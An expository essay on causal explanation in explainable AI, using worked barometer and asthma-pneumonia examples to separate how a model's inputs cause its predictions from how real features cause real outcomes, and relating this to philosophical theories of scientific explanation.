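# Causal Explanation in Explainable AI: Showing How a Model's Inputs Lead to Its Outputs

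## Background: explanations, trained models and causes

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to explain to people why an AI system produced a given output. For example, a loan applicant may want to know why a bank's software rejected their application. Researchers worked on the problem in the 1980s and then largely stopped. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) attributes the field's revival to ethical concerns and a lack of trust among users, which kept people from using many AI applications.

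Many writers in the field hold that an explanation of an output must state what caused it. Miller, for example, loosely defines explainable AI as an agent revealing the causes that underlie its own or another agent's decisions. Assessing this view requires defining some terms.

### Trained models

A model trained on data is a function that takes in features, which are recorded properties of a case, and returns a prediction of some outcome. Developers choose the general form of the function but leave many of its numbers unset. A training program then adjusts those numbers, using examples with known outcomes, until the predictions come close to those outcomes. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) cites the term "function-fitting" for this process.

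Miller's running example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods by features such as the number of legs, eyes and wings. In a rule-based expert system, people would write rules such as "if the animal has eight legs and no wings, answer 'spider'". A trained classifier learns only from pictures and their correct labels, and training may produce millions of numbers that nobody chose or can read as a rule.

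### The parts of an explanation

Miller imagines a person asking the program why it labelled image J a spider instead of a beetle. The program replies that the animal in the image has eight legs, while beetles have six. The program is the *explainer* because it gives the explanation, and the person is the *explainee* because they receive it. The *explanandum* is the fact that needs explaining, here that image J got the label "spider". The *explanans* is what explains it, here the eight legs.

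*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) adds an explanatory link, the relation that makes the explanans relevant to the explanandum. It reports that causal accounts of this link dominate in philosophy. On those accounts, the explanans has to make a difference to the explanandum, so the eight legs explain the label only if a different number of legs could have led the program to a different label.

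A *post-hoc explanation* is computed after training, for a model that people cannot read directly. For example, an engineer paints out two of the spider's legs, reruns the classifier, sees the label change to "beetle" and reports that the leg count mattered. Some models don't need a post-hoc explanation because people can inspect their workings directly. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) lists linear models, decision trees and rule-based systems as examples.

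*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes. Suppose that most of the spider pictures in the training data also show a web, and that the classifier's output depends on the web alone. "It has eight legs" is then true of the animal but played no part in producing the label. Freiesleben and König would call it a justification, which gives a good reason for the decision, rather than an explanation, which gives the actual reason. They also concede that a simple explanation of a complicated model cannot be faithful to every aspect of it, so a faithful account of one aspect may leave out a lot.

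### Seeing a low needle and forcing one

A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. When air pressure drops, the barometer falls, and a storm arrives shortly afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits this standard example of the difference between prediction and cause to Jeffrey, writing in 1969.

In an invented example, air pressure is low on 200 of 1,000 days. The barometer reads low on 95 percent of those days (190) and mistakenly reads low on 5 percent of the other 800 (40). Storms occur on 70 percent of the low-pressure days (140) and 5 percent of the others (40), regardless of the barometer's reading. The base rate of storms is therefore 18 percent (180 of 1,000 days).

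Now suppose someone sees a low barometer reading. The record has 230 such days. Storms broke on 133 of the 190 with low pressure and on 2 of the 40 without, so the chance of a storm given a low reading is 135/230, or 58.7 percent. Given a high reading, it is 45/770, or 5.8 percent. A statistical dependence like this, whatever its source, is called an *association*, and this one is strong enough to be useful for predicting storms.

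Suppose instead that someone opens the case every morning and pushes the needle down. The needle now reads low on all 1,000 days, but pushing it doesn't affect the air pressure. Storms break on the same 180 days, so the chance of a storm on a day with a low reading is back to the base rate of 18 percent. Setting a variable from outside like this is called an *intervention*. It is written do(X = x) to distinguish it from observing that X has the value x.

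Write A = 1 for low air pressure, B = 1 for a low barometer needle and S = 1 for a storm. Both results are averages of the same two storm rates, 70 percent and 5 percent, and only the weights differ:

- P(S = 1 | B = 1) = 0.826 × 0.70 + 0.174 × 0.05 = 0.587
- P(S = 1 | do(B = 1)) = 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.18

The probability of low pressure rises from 0.20 to 0.826 (190 days out of 230) when someone sees a low needle. It stays at 0.20 if someone forces the needle down, because the needle's position then no longer depends on the air pressure.

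Air pressure is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables associated though neither causes the other. Holding it fixed removes the association. Among the low-pressure days, storms broke on 133 of the 190 days with a low needle and on 7 of the 10 with a high one, which is 70 percent in both cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an example with the same structure. A potassium deficiency makes a woman called Cheryl likely both to eat bananas and to get migraines. Her chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana, but it is 0.26 whether an intervention makes her eat one or makes her abstain. Randomised drug trials aim to intervene in this sense. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance, which normally influence who takes it, no longer do.

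### The same case as a structural causal model

A *structural causal model* (SCM) states such a case as equations. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, traces the framework to his own work of 2000. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, count potential outcomes, structural equations and directed graphs as the three major frameworks. An SCM combines the last two.

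In the formal definition that Karimi gives, an SCM has four parts. There are background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and a probability distribution over them. Then there are the variables that the model accounts for, and for each of these an equation that produces its value from its direct causes and its background variables. For the barometer, with three independent background variables F, M and W, the equations are:

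- A = F, where F is 1 with probability 0.20. F stands for whatever brings on low pressure.
- B = A if M = 0, and B = 1 − A if M = 1. M marks a misreading and is 1 with probability 0.05.
- S = 1 if W is "always", or if W is "sensitive" and A = 1. Otherwise S = 0. W stands for everything else about the day's weather and is "always" with probability 0.05, "sensitive" with probability 0.65 and "never" with probability 0.30.

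These reproduce all the figures above. For instance, when pressure is low, storms occur on both "always" and "sensitive" days, which gives 0.05 + 0.65 = 0.70.

The causal graph has an arrow into each variable from every variable in its equation except the background variables, which gives B ← A → S. The graph contains less information than the equations because it shows which variables depend on which, but not how.

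Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, the equations in an SCM have a direction. The effect is on the left, its causes are on the right, and the equation can't be rearranged to swap them. This direction lets an SCM represent interventions. To compute do(B = 1), one replaces the equation for B with B = 1 and leaves the other equations alone. On the graph, this erases the arrow from A to B. Since B does not appear in the equation for S, the probability of a storm stays at 18 percent. Intervening on the pressure itself changes that probability, because A does appear in the equation for S. The result is 70 percent under do(A = 1) and 5 percent under do(A = 0).

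Changes spread from causes to effects and never back. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a gas grill with the knob at high and the meat well done. If someone intervenes to set the flame to low, the meat comes out rare, but the knob stays at high.

### What would have happened

A *counterfactual* is about how a past case would have turned out if something had been different. Suppose the needle was low yesterday and a storm broke. A counterfactual question is whether the storm would still have come if someone had held the needle up. Answering this with an SCM takes three steps, which Karimi's paper calls abduction, action and prediction.

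Abduction infers the background factors from what actually happened. Of the 135 days in the record with both a low needle and a storm, 133 had low pressure, so yesterday very probably did too. Since a storm broke, the background factors, whatever their exact values, must combine to produce one. Action replaces the equation for the variable in question, here B, with B = 0. Prediction recomputes everything else from the inferred background factors and the altered equations. Nothing in the equation for S has changed, so the storm still comes with probability 1.

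By contrast, do(B = 0) gives 18 percent, because the intervention query is about a day of which nothing else is known, whereas the counterfactual takes into account that there was a storm yesterday.

If the air pressure had stayed up yesterday, the storm would still have come only if W was "always". That is true of one in fourteen low-pressure storms (0.05 out of 0.70), or 9.5 of the 133 on average, and of both storms without low pressure. The probability that yesterday's storm would still have come is therefore 11.5/135, or 8.5 percent. A plain do(A = 0) gives 5 percent. The difference comes from abduction, which takes into account that there was a storm yesterday, and W is more likely to be "always" on a day with a storm than on an average day.

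The 8.5 percent figure depends on the exact form of the equations. Suppose that two independent chances determine whether it storms, one for whether it would storm under low pressure (0.70) and one for whether it would storm otherwise (0.05). The probabilities for every association and intervention stay exactly the same, but the counterfactual probability drops to 6.4 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that without a complete set of equations, one can generally find only upper and lower bounds on the probability of a counterfactual.

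Pearl's *causal hierarchy* generalises this. It ranks the three kinds of query, with association at the bottom, intervention above it and counterfactuals at the top. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning* states that answering a question at one level takes information from that level or a higher one. Miller matches the levels to questions an explainee might ask. "What happened?" may need only associations, "how did it happen?" needs interventions and "why did it happen?" needs counterfactuals, so he rates why-questions the hardest to answer.

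### A trained model as something to intervene on

Suppose a developer trains a model on the 1,000 days to predict storms from the needle alone. If the training goes well, the model gives the chance of a storm as about 59 percent for a low needle and about 6 percent for a high one. As information about the weather, these numbers belong on the bottom level. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised learning (training on examples with known outcomes) on that level. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) states that standard machine learning models can generally handle only observational questions, and that questions on the higher levels require dedicated causal models.

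But the reading does cause the model's prediction, even though it does not cause the storm. Anyone with access to the model can change its input, and replacing a high reading with a low one raises the output from 6 percent to 59 percent. This is an intervention in the full sense, because the person sets the input from outside and air pressure therefore cannot confound the result.

Karimi writes a neural network as an SCM. The layers and outputs are the variables that the equations determine, and the particular input and any outside randomness are the background factors. The network's equations are already in the computer, whereas someone had to make up the equations for the weather. To find out what the model would have returned yesterday if the needle had been high, we can change the input, keep any random numbers the same, and run the model again.

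## The claim that explanations must be causal, and its two readings

The needle's reading causes the storm model's prediction but doesn't cause the storm. Someone who asks what caused a prediction may therefore be asking about the model or about the weather, and writers who demand causal explanations don't always say which they mean.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vilone and Longo, 2020) reviews about 350 articles and lists more than thirty notions that researchers connect with explainability. Causality appears in two versions. In a table of definitions, it is the capacity of an explanation method to clarify the relationship between input and output. In the text, Vilone and Longo go further and say that explanations must make the causal relationships between inputs and predictions explicit, especially when users can't see them for themselves.

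An explanation can satisfy one version of the claim and not the other. Suppose someone uses 100 pictures of eight-legged animals and 100 of six-legged ones to test the arthropod classifier that responds only to webs. Webs appear in 90 pictures in the first group and 5 in the second, so the classifier answers "spider" for 90 percent of the eight-legged animals and 5 percent of the six-legged ones. A chart of those two percentages clarifies a relationship between input and output, so it arguably satisfies the table's version. But it doesn't give a cause, because painting out the legs would leave every answer unchanged.

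### What the cited works ask for

Vilone and Longo call causality a fundamental attribute of explainability, citing five works for this and a sixth in their table entry. These works differ a good deal on what should be explained causally.

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, write about planners, programs that work out a sequence of actions for reaching a goal. They want explanations to show causality among the actions, as in "I get the key first so that I can open the door later". Such links can be hard to spot. In an electricity network, one planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to keep the supply within thermal limits during the evening peak, when demand would be too high to reconfigure the network.

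The causal links in a plan come from a description of the world that people normally write by hand, stating what each action requires and brings about. The worry that a program has learned a misleading association from data therefore doesn't arise in the same way, although the description can still be wrong. In another of Fox and colleagues' examples, an underwater vehicle's plan relies on a connection between two waypoints that is in the planner's description, but the vehicle observes during the mission that the connection doesn't exist.

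Fox and colleagues also intervene on the planner itself. To explain why it chose one of two rovers to collect a rock sample, they forbid that choice and run the planner again. The new plan takes 63 time units instead of 53. This is much closer to what Vilone and Longo demand, since it shows how changing a program's input changes its output.

*Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (Chajewska and Halpern, 1997) long predates the current interest in explaining trained models. Vilone and Longo also cite it for "cognitive relief", the degree to which an explanation makes a fact less surprising to someone whose beliefs it contradicts. Halpern's later work also takes account of the explainee's beliefs. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) sets out a definition Halpern gave in 2016, under which an explanation must, roughly, cause the explanandum and is relative to the situations an agent considers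 possible. If a forest fire requires both lightning and a dropped match, an agent who knows this and sees the fire already knows about the match, so the match is only a trivial explanation. The definition could also apply to a program's output if someone wrote the program as a causal model.

The sixth work, by Ha, Lee and Kim (2018), is about people's attitudes. Vilone and Longo cite it for the claim that people naturally attribute events to causes, and add that users therefore see a system as more human-like when it explains its inferences causally. That may give developers a reason to offer causal explanations, but it doesn't show that an explanation without causes is defective. An explanation could also make a system seem human-like while being wrong about what caused the output.

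In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) asks what people can learn about the world from a model beyond its predictions. He finds that researchers want interpretable models for different and sometimes conflicting reasons. Vilone and Longo cite him for the point that inferring causes depends heavily on prior knowledge. That point is about causes in the world, and finding out how a model's inputs affect its output does not require such knowledge.

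The remaining two works focus on the person receiving the explanation. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, argue that medicine needs "causability", the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert causal understanding. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argue that AI researchers tend to build explanatory agents for themselves rather than for users, and should learn from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science.

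The six works may all support giving causes a place in explanations, but they could still differ greatly on which causes an explanation of a prediction has to contain, so it would be a mistake to count them as six endorsements of one requirement.

### Causal explanation as a recipe

*The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) reviews 51 publications on how causality and explainable AI relate. It reports a more specific definition from Kim and colleagues (2021), in which an explanation is causal when it arises from constructing a causal model and serves as a "recipe" for reconstructing the prediction. Kim and colleagues hold that intelligent systems must be able to give such explanations when their decisions are critical or hard to understand. A causal explanation is also scientific when it answers a why-question, whereas an answer to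 "How does a personal computer work?" would be descriptive.

*Reconstruction* means that the explainee rebuilds the system's *inferential process*, the steps by which it gets from an input to an output, well enough to say what the system would do with other inputs. One recipe for the storm model is to return 59 percent for a low needle and 6 percent for a high one. Anyone who has this recipe can reproduce every prediction the model makes to the nearest percent, even if they have never heard of air pressure.

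The definition goes back to a preprint of the same work, *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, by Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020). They call causal explanation "perhaps the most strict form of explanation" and place explanations on an informal scale of quality. Explanation by authority, such as a parent telling a teenager "Because I said so", is towards the low end. Causal explanation is higher up because it should let someone recreate the chain of inference that led to a prediction.

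So they treat causal explanation as an especially demanding kind, but allow other kinds. They also propose five levels of explainable systems, with a checklist of attributes for each level. The checklist includes an explicit representation of the explanation, alternative explanations, knowledge of the explainee and interaction with them, but not causality. Vilone and Longo's claim that explanations must be causal is therefore stronger.

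In the preprint, the part about why-questions comes from a separate discussion of Hempel and Oppenheim's model of scientific explanation, in which an explanation deduces the explanandum from laws and particular facts. Carloni and colleagues note that, for Hempel, causal explanations were only a special case of such deductions. Answering a why-question and stating a cause are therefore two conditions, and an explanation could meet one without the other.

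The phrase "causal model" is also a problem. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe causal models as graphs of causes and effects that rest on prior knowledge and help explain a phenomenon. For the storm example, this suggests a graph of the weather, with arrows from air pressure to the needle and to storms. But a recipe for reconstructing the *prediction* needs a description of the program, which the weather graph doesn't contain.

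They nearly raise this problem when they discuss a program that concludes that Socrates is mortal from the premises that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. One explanation describes how the program combined the premises, and another describes what it means to be a man and to be mortal. If the program had concluded that Socrates is a duck, people would distrust the conclusion because of its meaning, regardless of the mechanism. A recipe for reconstructing that conclusion could still be accurate in every step.

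Atakishiyev and colleagues add that many explainees, such as physicians and lawyers, would prefer explanations in the terms of their own field. They think a system must go beyond correlated features to provide these. A physician can reasonably want such an explanation, but a recipe can meet the definition without providing one.

Some researchers reject the requirement altogether. Carloni and colleagues cite Sovrano and colleagues (2019), who argue that several kinds of non-causal explanation can also be useful. In a pilot study by Taschdjian (2020), participants preferred causal explanations only when the explanations were charts, and liked them least when they were text. This is weak evidence against the requirement, since people may dislike an explanation that would let them reconstruct the system's reasoning. But it suggests that stating the causes isn't enough to satisfy the person receiving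 the explanation.

### Other requirements that are easy to confuse with causality

Vilone and Longo's table also contains faithfulness, completeness, informativeness and transparency. An explanation can be causal and still fall short on most of them.

Suppose a bank's model rejects everyone who earns less than 30,000 a year or has missed more than two payments, and accepts everyone else. It rejects an applicant who earns 25,000 and has missed no payments. The bank tells her, "Your income was under 30,000." This explanation states a cause, because the model would have accepted her if the bank had entered her income as 30,000 and changed nothing else.

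*Faithfulness*, in the table, is a method's ability to select the truly relevant features. The statement "The model used your income and your missed payments" does select them, but it doesn't tell the applicant what would have changed the decision. "We rejected you because of missed payments" is a causal claim, but it is false. Whether an explanation is causal depends on the kind of claim it makes, while its faithfulness, in the broader sense of describing what the model really computes, depends on whether that claim is true of the model.

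*Completeness* is how fully an explanation describes the underlying system. The bank's explanation leaves out the rule about missed payments. If the applicant gets a pay rise, misses three payments and applies again, the second rejection will surprise her. A recipe that works for other inputs therefore has to be more complete than a statement of what caused one decision. But completeness alone isn't enough. A printout of all the numbers in a large neural network is complete, but few people could use it to work out which input made the difference.

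*Informativeness* is the capacity to provide useful information to end-users, so it depends on who the user is. The same causal claim about the 30,000 threshold tells the applicant something new but tells the employee who wrote the rule nothing.

*Transparency* is the capacity to explain how the system works even when it behaves unexpectedly. Suppose a clerk leaves the income field blank for someone who earns 80,000. The software stores the blank as zero, and the model rejects the application. The explanation "Your income was under 30,000" correctly identifies the input that caused the output, but it would baffle the applicant. A transparent explanation would include how the software handles blanks.

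### Where the argument changes its subject

Vilone and Longo go on to raise a difficulty. Models trained on data discover and exploit associations, and nothing guarantees that there is a causal relationship behind an association. With its assumptions spelled out, the argument that this seems to suggest runs as follows:

1. To explain something is to state what caused it.
2. What explainable AI has to explain is a model's prediction.
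3. An explanation must therefore state the causal relationships between the inputs and the prediction.
4. A trained model relies on associations, which may not be causal.
5. Explanations of trained models may therefore have no causal relationships to state.

Vilone and Longo assert steps 3 and 4 but do not draw the conclusion. Carloni and colleagues come close when they summarise a group of papers that criticise explainable AI. They write that, since today's models learn correlations, "causal explanations cannot be provided for AI yet".

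The conclusion doesn't follow, because "causal" applies to two different relations. An explanation of a prediction needs the *input-to-prediction relation*, which is how a change made to an input changes the model's own output. The worry about associations concerns the *feature-to-outcome relation*, which is how a change in the real quantity that a feature records changes the real outcome. If f is the model, x and x′ are two values of an input X, and Y is the outcome, then with the other inputs held fixed the two relations are:

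- Input to prediction: f(x′) − f(x)
- Feature to outcome: P(Y = 1 | do(X = x′)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = x))

For the needle in the storm model, the first is about 53 percentage points and the second is zero. So when someone asks why the model predicted a storm, there is a large causal effect to report, even though the association the model relies on is not causal.

One way to repair the argument is to change what needs explaining. Freiesleben and König point out that writers in the field disagree about whether this is the model or the real-world phenomenon it models. If it is the phenomenon, learned associations are a serious obstacle. But the demand also becomes much harder to meet, because explaining a storm forecast would then require explaining storms.

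It is unclear whether Vilone and Longo want explanations to identify causes in the world or only causes of the model's predictions. They say that scientists can turn associations into hypotheses and test them in experiments, but that this is outside the scope of explanation methods, which suggests that they want to explain the prediction. However, in the same section they list reasons for explaining models, taken from Adadi and Berrada (2018), that include discovering new knowledge and learning about relationships. If a user wants to learn about relationships in the world, an account of the model is at most a starting point.

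The two relations can even run in opposite directions. Vilone and Longo describe REX, an explanation tool for expert systems that mapped what a program had done onto textbook knowledge. In their example, a program has to find out why the uplift pressure on a concrete dam is too high. It infers from damaged drainage pipes that soil is eroding under the dam. The textbook account starts from the erosion, which breaks the pipes, slows the drainage and so raises the pressure.

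The entry for the pipes helps to cause the program's answer, "erosion", whereas under the dam the erosion causes the damage to the pipes. Changing the entry to "pipes intact" might change the program's answer, but on this account repairing the real pipes wouldn't stop the erosion. REX gave users the explanation about the dam, which may well be more useful to an engineer but would mislead someone who wanted to predict how the program would respond to a different input.

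Carloni and colleagues take a related contrast from Zednik and Boelsen (2022) about *counterfactual explanations*, which state how an input would have had to differ for the output to differ. In the first example, a bank's software rejects a loan application, and doubling the client's income would have led to acceptance. They call this explanation a perfect guide to causes, because the software's decision is the outcome itself. In the second, a program estimates a patient's risk of type 2 diabetes, and a lower weight would have reduced the estimate. Here the explanation is an imperfect guide, because the program only approximates the biology, so losing weight might lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

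This contrast is helpful but slightly too simple. The bank's software presumably rejects people because it expects them not to repay. Doubling the client's income would change the decision, but whether it would make the client more likely to repay is a question about the world, like the one about weight and diabetes. The bank's case seems simpler because the client is asking about the decision. If the bank's managers asked whether higher incomes lead to more repayment, the counterfactual explanation would help them no more than it helps the patient.

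### Asthma and pneumonia

A well-known medical case shows what can happen when someone mistakes one relation for the other. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could have used such predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one system in this project learned a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

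The pattern was really in the data, because pneumonia patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions in the project, but the researchers considered them too risky to use on patients because the networks might have learned the asthma pattern, or others like it, without anyone noticing. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on pneumonia data. The asthma pattern turned up again, but experts could see it and remove it.

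We can calculate both relations using invented figures. Suppose that without intensive care, 10 percent of pneumonia patients without asthma die and 20 percent of those with asthma die. Intensive care cuts any patient's risk of death to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The hospital gives it to every patient with asthma and to nobody else, and the two groups are alike in all other respects.

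| Risk of death | No asthma | Asthma | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets intensive care | 10% | 20% | +10 points |
| Everybody gets intensive care | 2.5% | 5% | +2.5 points |
| Hospital's policy | 10% | 5% | −5 points |
| Model's prediction | 10% | 5% | −5 points |

The hospital's records show only what happens under its policy, so a model that learns from them well will predict 10 percent without asthma and 5 percent with it. It is therefore true, as a causal statement about the model, that changing the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" lowers the prediction by 5 percentage points.

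The feature-to-outcome relation depends on what happens to the care. Let A be asthma, C intensive care and D death, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The hospital's policy is the structural equation C = A. An intervention on asthma alone leaves this equation in place, so the care comes with the asthma. An intervention that also sets C to 0 replaces the equation and withholds the care:

- Under the policy: P(D = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(D = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05
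- With care withheld: P(D = 1 | do(A = 1, C = 0)) − P(D = 1 | do(A = 0, C = 0)) = 0.20 − 0.10 = +0.10

The result under the policy is the *total effect* of asthma, which includes the effect of the care that asthma brings about. Unlike in the barometer example, these figures have no confounder, and the association between asthma and survival is causal. The danger is that the association holds only as long as the hospital keeps its policy.

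The model's 5 points and the hospital's 5 points match because the model has learned the data well, but they are separate facts. If the hospital stopped giving intensive care to patients with asthma, the real difference would change from −5 to +10 points, but the model would keep subtracting 5 points until someone retrained it. If a developer instead deleted the asthma column, and no other feature revealed which patients had asthma, asthma would no longer affect the prediction but would still affect patients in the hospital as before.

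Which figure someone needs depends on what they want to do with it. Freiesleben and König make a similar point about counterfactual explanations. Citing age doesn't help people get a better decision, because nobody can become younger, but it may be what someone needs to contest a decision as discriminatory.

An auditor who checks the model needs to know about the 5-point drop in the prediction. They can find it by changing the entry and rerunning the model, and they need medical knowledge only to recognise that the drop is dangerous. An explanation that replaced this figure with the medically more sensible +10 would be unfaithful to the model and would hide the problem the auditor is there to find.

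A patient with asthma may want to know how her condition affects her chances in this hospital. The answer is the total effect under the policy, which is also −5 points. Unlike the auditor's figure, it assumes that the two groups of patients are otherwise alike and that she will get the care. It doesn't show that asthma protects people from pneumonia, because her risk would be 20 percent if she were sent home.

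A doctor who decides who gets intensive care needs the +10 points, because the decision depends on patients' risk without that care. If only one bed is left, the benefit of the care matters too. Intensive care lowers the risk by 15 points for a patient with asthma and by 7.5 points for a patient without. The model can't estimate any of these figures, because its training data contain no patients with asthma who went without intensive care and no patients without asthma who received it. If the doctor takes the model's −5 as a reason to send patients with asthma home, 20 out of every 100 of them will die instead of 5.

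## Whether to explain is to give causes: the argument from scientific explanation

The case for causal explanations of AI rests on the premise that explaining something means stating what caused it. Philosophers of science have argued about this premise since the mid-twentieth century. The causal view gained support largely because philosophers found problems with an older view.

### Explanation as derivation from laws

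On the older view, to explain an event is to derive it from laws of nature. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, give the example of a mercury thermometer placed in hot water. The mercury drops briefly, then rises. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks into the extra space. The mercury then heats up, expands much more than the glass, and rises. The explanans consists of particular facts (the tube is glass, it contains mercury, and it is put in hot water) and general laws about how glass and mercury respond to heat. Together they entail the explanandum, which is the mercury's drop and rise.

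Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, where "nomological" roughly means "lawful". It sets four conditions:

- The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans.
- The explanans must contain general laws, and the derivation must need them.
- It must be possible, at least in principle, to test the explanans by experiment or observation.
- The explanans must be true.

Hempel and Oppenheim add that explanation and prediction have the same form. The derivation explains the mercury's drop and rise if we already know they happened, and predicts them if we carry it out beforehand. They therefore consider the explanation "the car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed" incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone.

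Hempel and Oppenheim also describe their own pattern of explanation as causal. They say the conditions in the explanans jointly "cause" the event in the sense that such an event occurs whenever conditions of that kind do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel and most other early supporters of the model were unwilling to take causation as a basic notion and wanted to analyse it in terms of regularities. So in 1948, the claim that explanations state causes did not yet compete with the claim that they are derivations from laws.

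A trained model meets the four conditions almost automatically. The program returns f(x) for every input x, this input was x, so the output was f(x). Philosophers disagree about what makes a generalisation a law, but this one has no exceptions as long as the computer works properly. Every output of a neural network therefore arguably has a deductive-nomological explanation, consisting of the input and all the network's numbers, but this explanation would help almost nobody.

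The truth condition is harder to meet. Suppose an engineer summarizes a network with a short rule that matches its output for 95 percent of inputs. The rule is false as a statement about all inputs, so on a strict reading of the condition it can't explain any of the outputs, even those it matches.

### The flagpole and the pills

Two well-known counterexamples show that a derivation can meet all four conditions without explaining anything. In one, a flagpole of height h stands on level ground with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon, so its shadow has length s = h / tan θ. If the pole is 10 metres high and the sun is at 30 degrees, the shadow is 17.3 metres long, and the pole's height helps to explain that length. We can also rearrange the formula to h = s × tan θ and derive the height from the shadow. This derivation is just as valid and uses the same laws about light, but nobody thinks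 the pole is 10 metres high because its shadow is 17.3 metres long.

The other counterexample comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. John Jones regularly takes birth control pills. No man who regularly takes them gets pregnant, so John Jones doesn't get pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills are irrelevant.

Salmon argued that both derivations fail to explain because they don't give a cause. The pole causes the shadow, not the reverse, and the pills make no difference to whether Jones gets pregnant. This is plausible, but the counterexamples show only that derivation from laws isn't enough for explanation. The missing condition could be something other than causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Friedman and Kitcher pursued roughly this option, proposing that explanations unify what we know.

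Suppose a surveying program takes the length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun and returns the height of the pole. It returned 10 metres because someone entered 17.3 metres for the shadow. If they had entered twice that, it would have returned 20. The derivation of height from shadow, which fails to explain the height of the pole, does explain the program's output, because the program computes heights from shadows. So the flagpole example supports causal explanations of predictions, as long as they follow the direction of the computation, as in the example of the dam.

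### Salmon and Lewis on causes

Salmon first used statistics to try to capture what was missing. On his statistical-relevance model, a property C helps to explain why a member of group A has property B only if P(B | A, C) differs from P(B | A). Birth control pills can help to explain why a woman doesn't become pregnant, because they lower the probability that she will, but they can't explain why a man doesn't, because his probability is zero with or without them.

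Requiring statistical relevance excludes irrelevant factors, but it can't always identify the causes. If B causes both A and C, the pattern of statistical relevance among the three can be the same as if A causes B and B causes C, so someone who has only the statistics can't tell which explanation is right.

In 1984 Salmon replaced this with the causal-mechanical model, which explains an event by tracing the physical processes and interactions that led to it. A causal process can carry a mark, as a scuffed baseball keeps its scuff while it flies through the air. A moving shadow is not a causal process, because a change made to its outline at one point disappears unless someone keeps renewing it. An interaction occurs when two processes meet and change each other, as when two cars collide and dent each other.

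If we took this model literally, we would explain a loan decision by following electrical signals through a computer's chips. Such an account would include many causes, but the applicant couldn't learn from it that her income mattered and her postcode didn't. Someone would still have to work out which signals made a difference to the decision.

The philosopher David Lewis required much less. On his account, to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, so naming one cause can be enough. "The model used your income" would then explain the rejection, though only slightly.

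### Woodward: what would change under an intervention

James Woodward's interventionist account says more precisely which causal information explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets it out in detail. C causes E if and only if there is a possible intervention on C that would change E or the probabilities of its values. To explain why E has the value e, one needs:

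1. a true generalisation E = f(C) that passes this test for causation,
2. the fact that C has the value c, from which E = e follows, and
3. information, from the same generalisation, about how E would have differed if C had been different.

The third condition does most of the work. Woodward calls the questions it covers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

If someone cuts the flagpole down to 5 metres, the formula correctly gives a shadow of 8.7 metres. But suppose someone holds up a board that lengthens the shadow to 34.6 metres. If we read the rearranged formula as a claim about interventions on the shadow, it wrongly implies that the pole is now 20 metres high. Similarly, the pills don't explain why John Jones isn't pregnant, because he still wouldn't get pregnant if he stopped taking them.

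Unlike the deductive-nomological model, Woodward's account doesn't require laws of nature. According to Hooke's law, a spring pulls with a force proportional to how far it is stretched. This stops being true if the spring is stretched too far, but within that limit the generalisation can explain why the spring pulls as hard as it does. Woodward calls a generalisation *invariant* under the interventions for which it continues to hold.

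An explanation is deeper if it answers more what-if questions about what it explains. Galileo's law, v = gt, gives the speed of a falling body from how long it has been falling. From Newton's law of gravitation we can also work out how the speed would change if the earth had a different mass or the body were much further away, so it gives a deeper explanation. Covering more cases doesn't by itself add depth. If we join Galileo's law to Boyle's law about gases, the result applies to more things, but we learn nothing new from it about what the pressure of a gas depends on.

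### Do these accounts apply to trained models?

Philosophers disagree about whether explainable AI produces explanations at all. Durán (2021), who proposes a "scientific XAI", holds that much of the field's current output classifies without explaining. "The network put image J in the class 'spider'" would be an example, because it only restates the label to be explained. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) list Buijsman (2022) among the critics who consider the word "explanation" largely misplaced in the field, because its methods' outputs are nothing like the claims philosophers call explanations. Buijsman bases his own definition of explanation, and a measure of its depth, on Woodward's account. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), whom Boge and Mosig count among the optimists, hold that the traditional accounts of explanation already apply to neural networks.

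The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Erasmus and colleagues are right if the question is whether anything about a neural network could explain its output, since its computations are as open to causal explanation as other physical events. But a particular tool may still fail to provide such an explanation.

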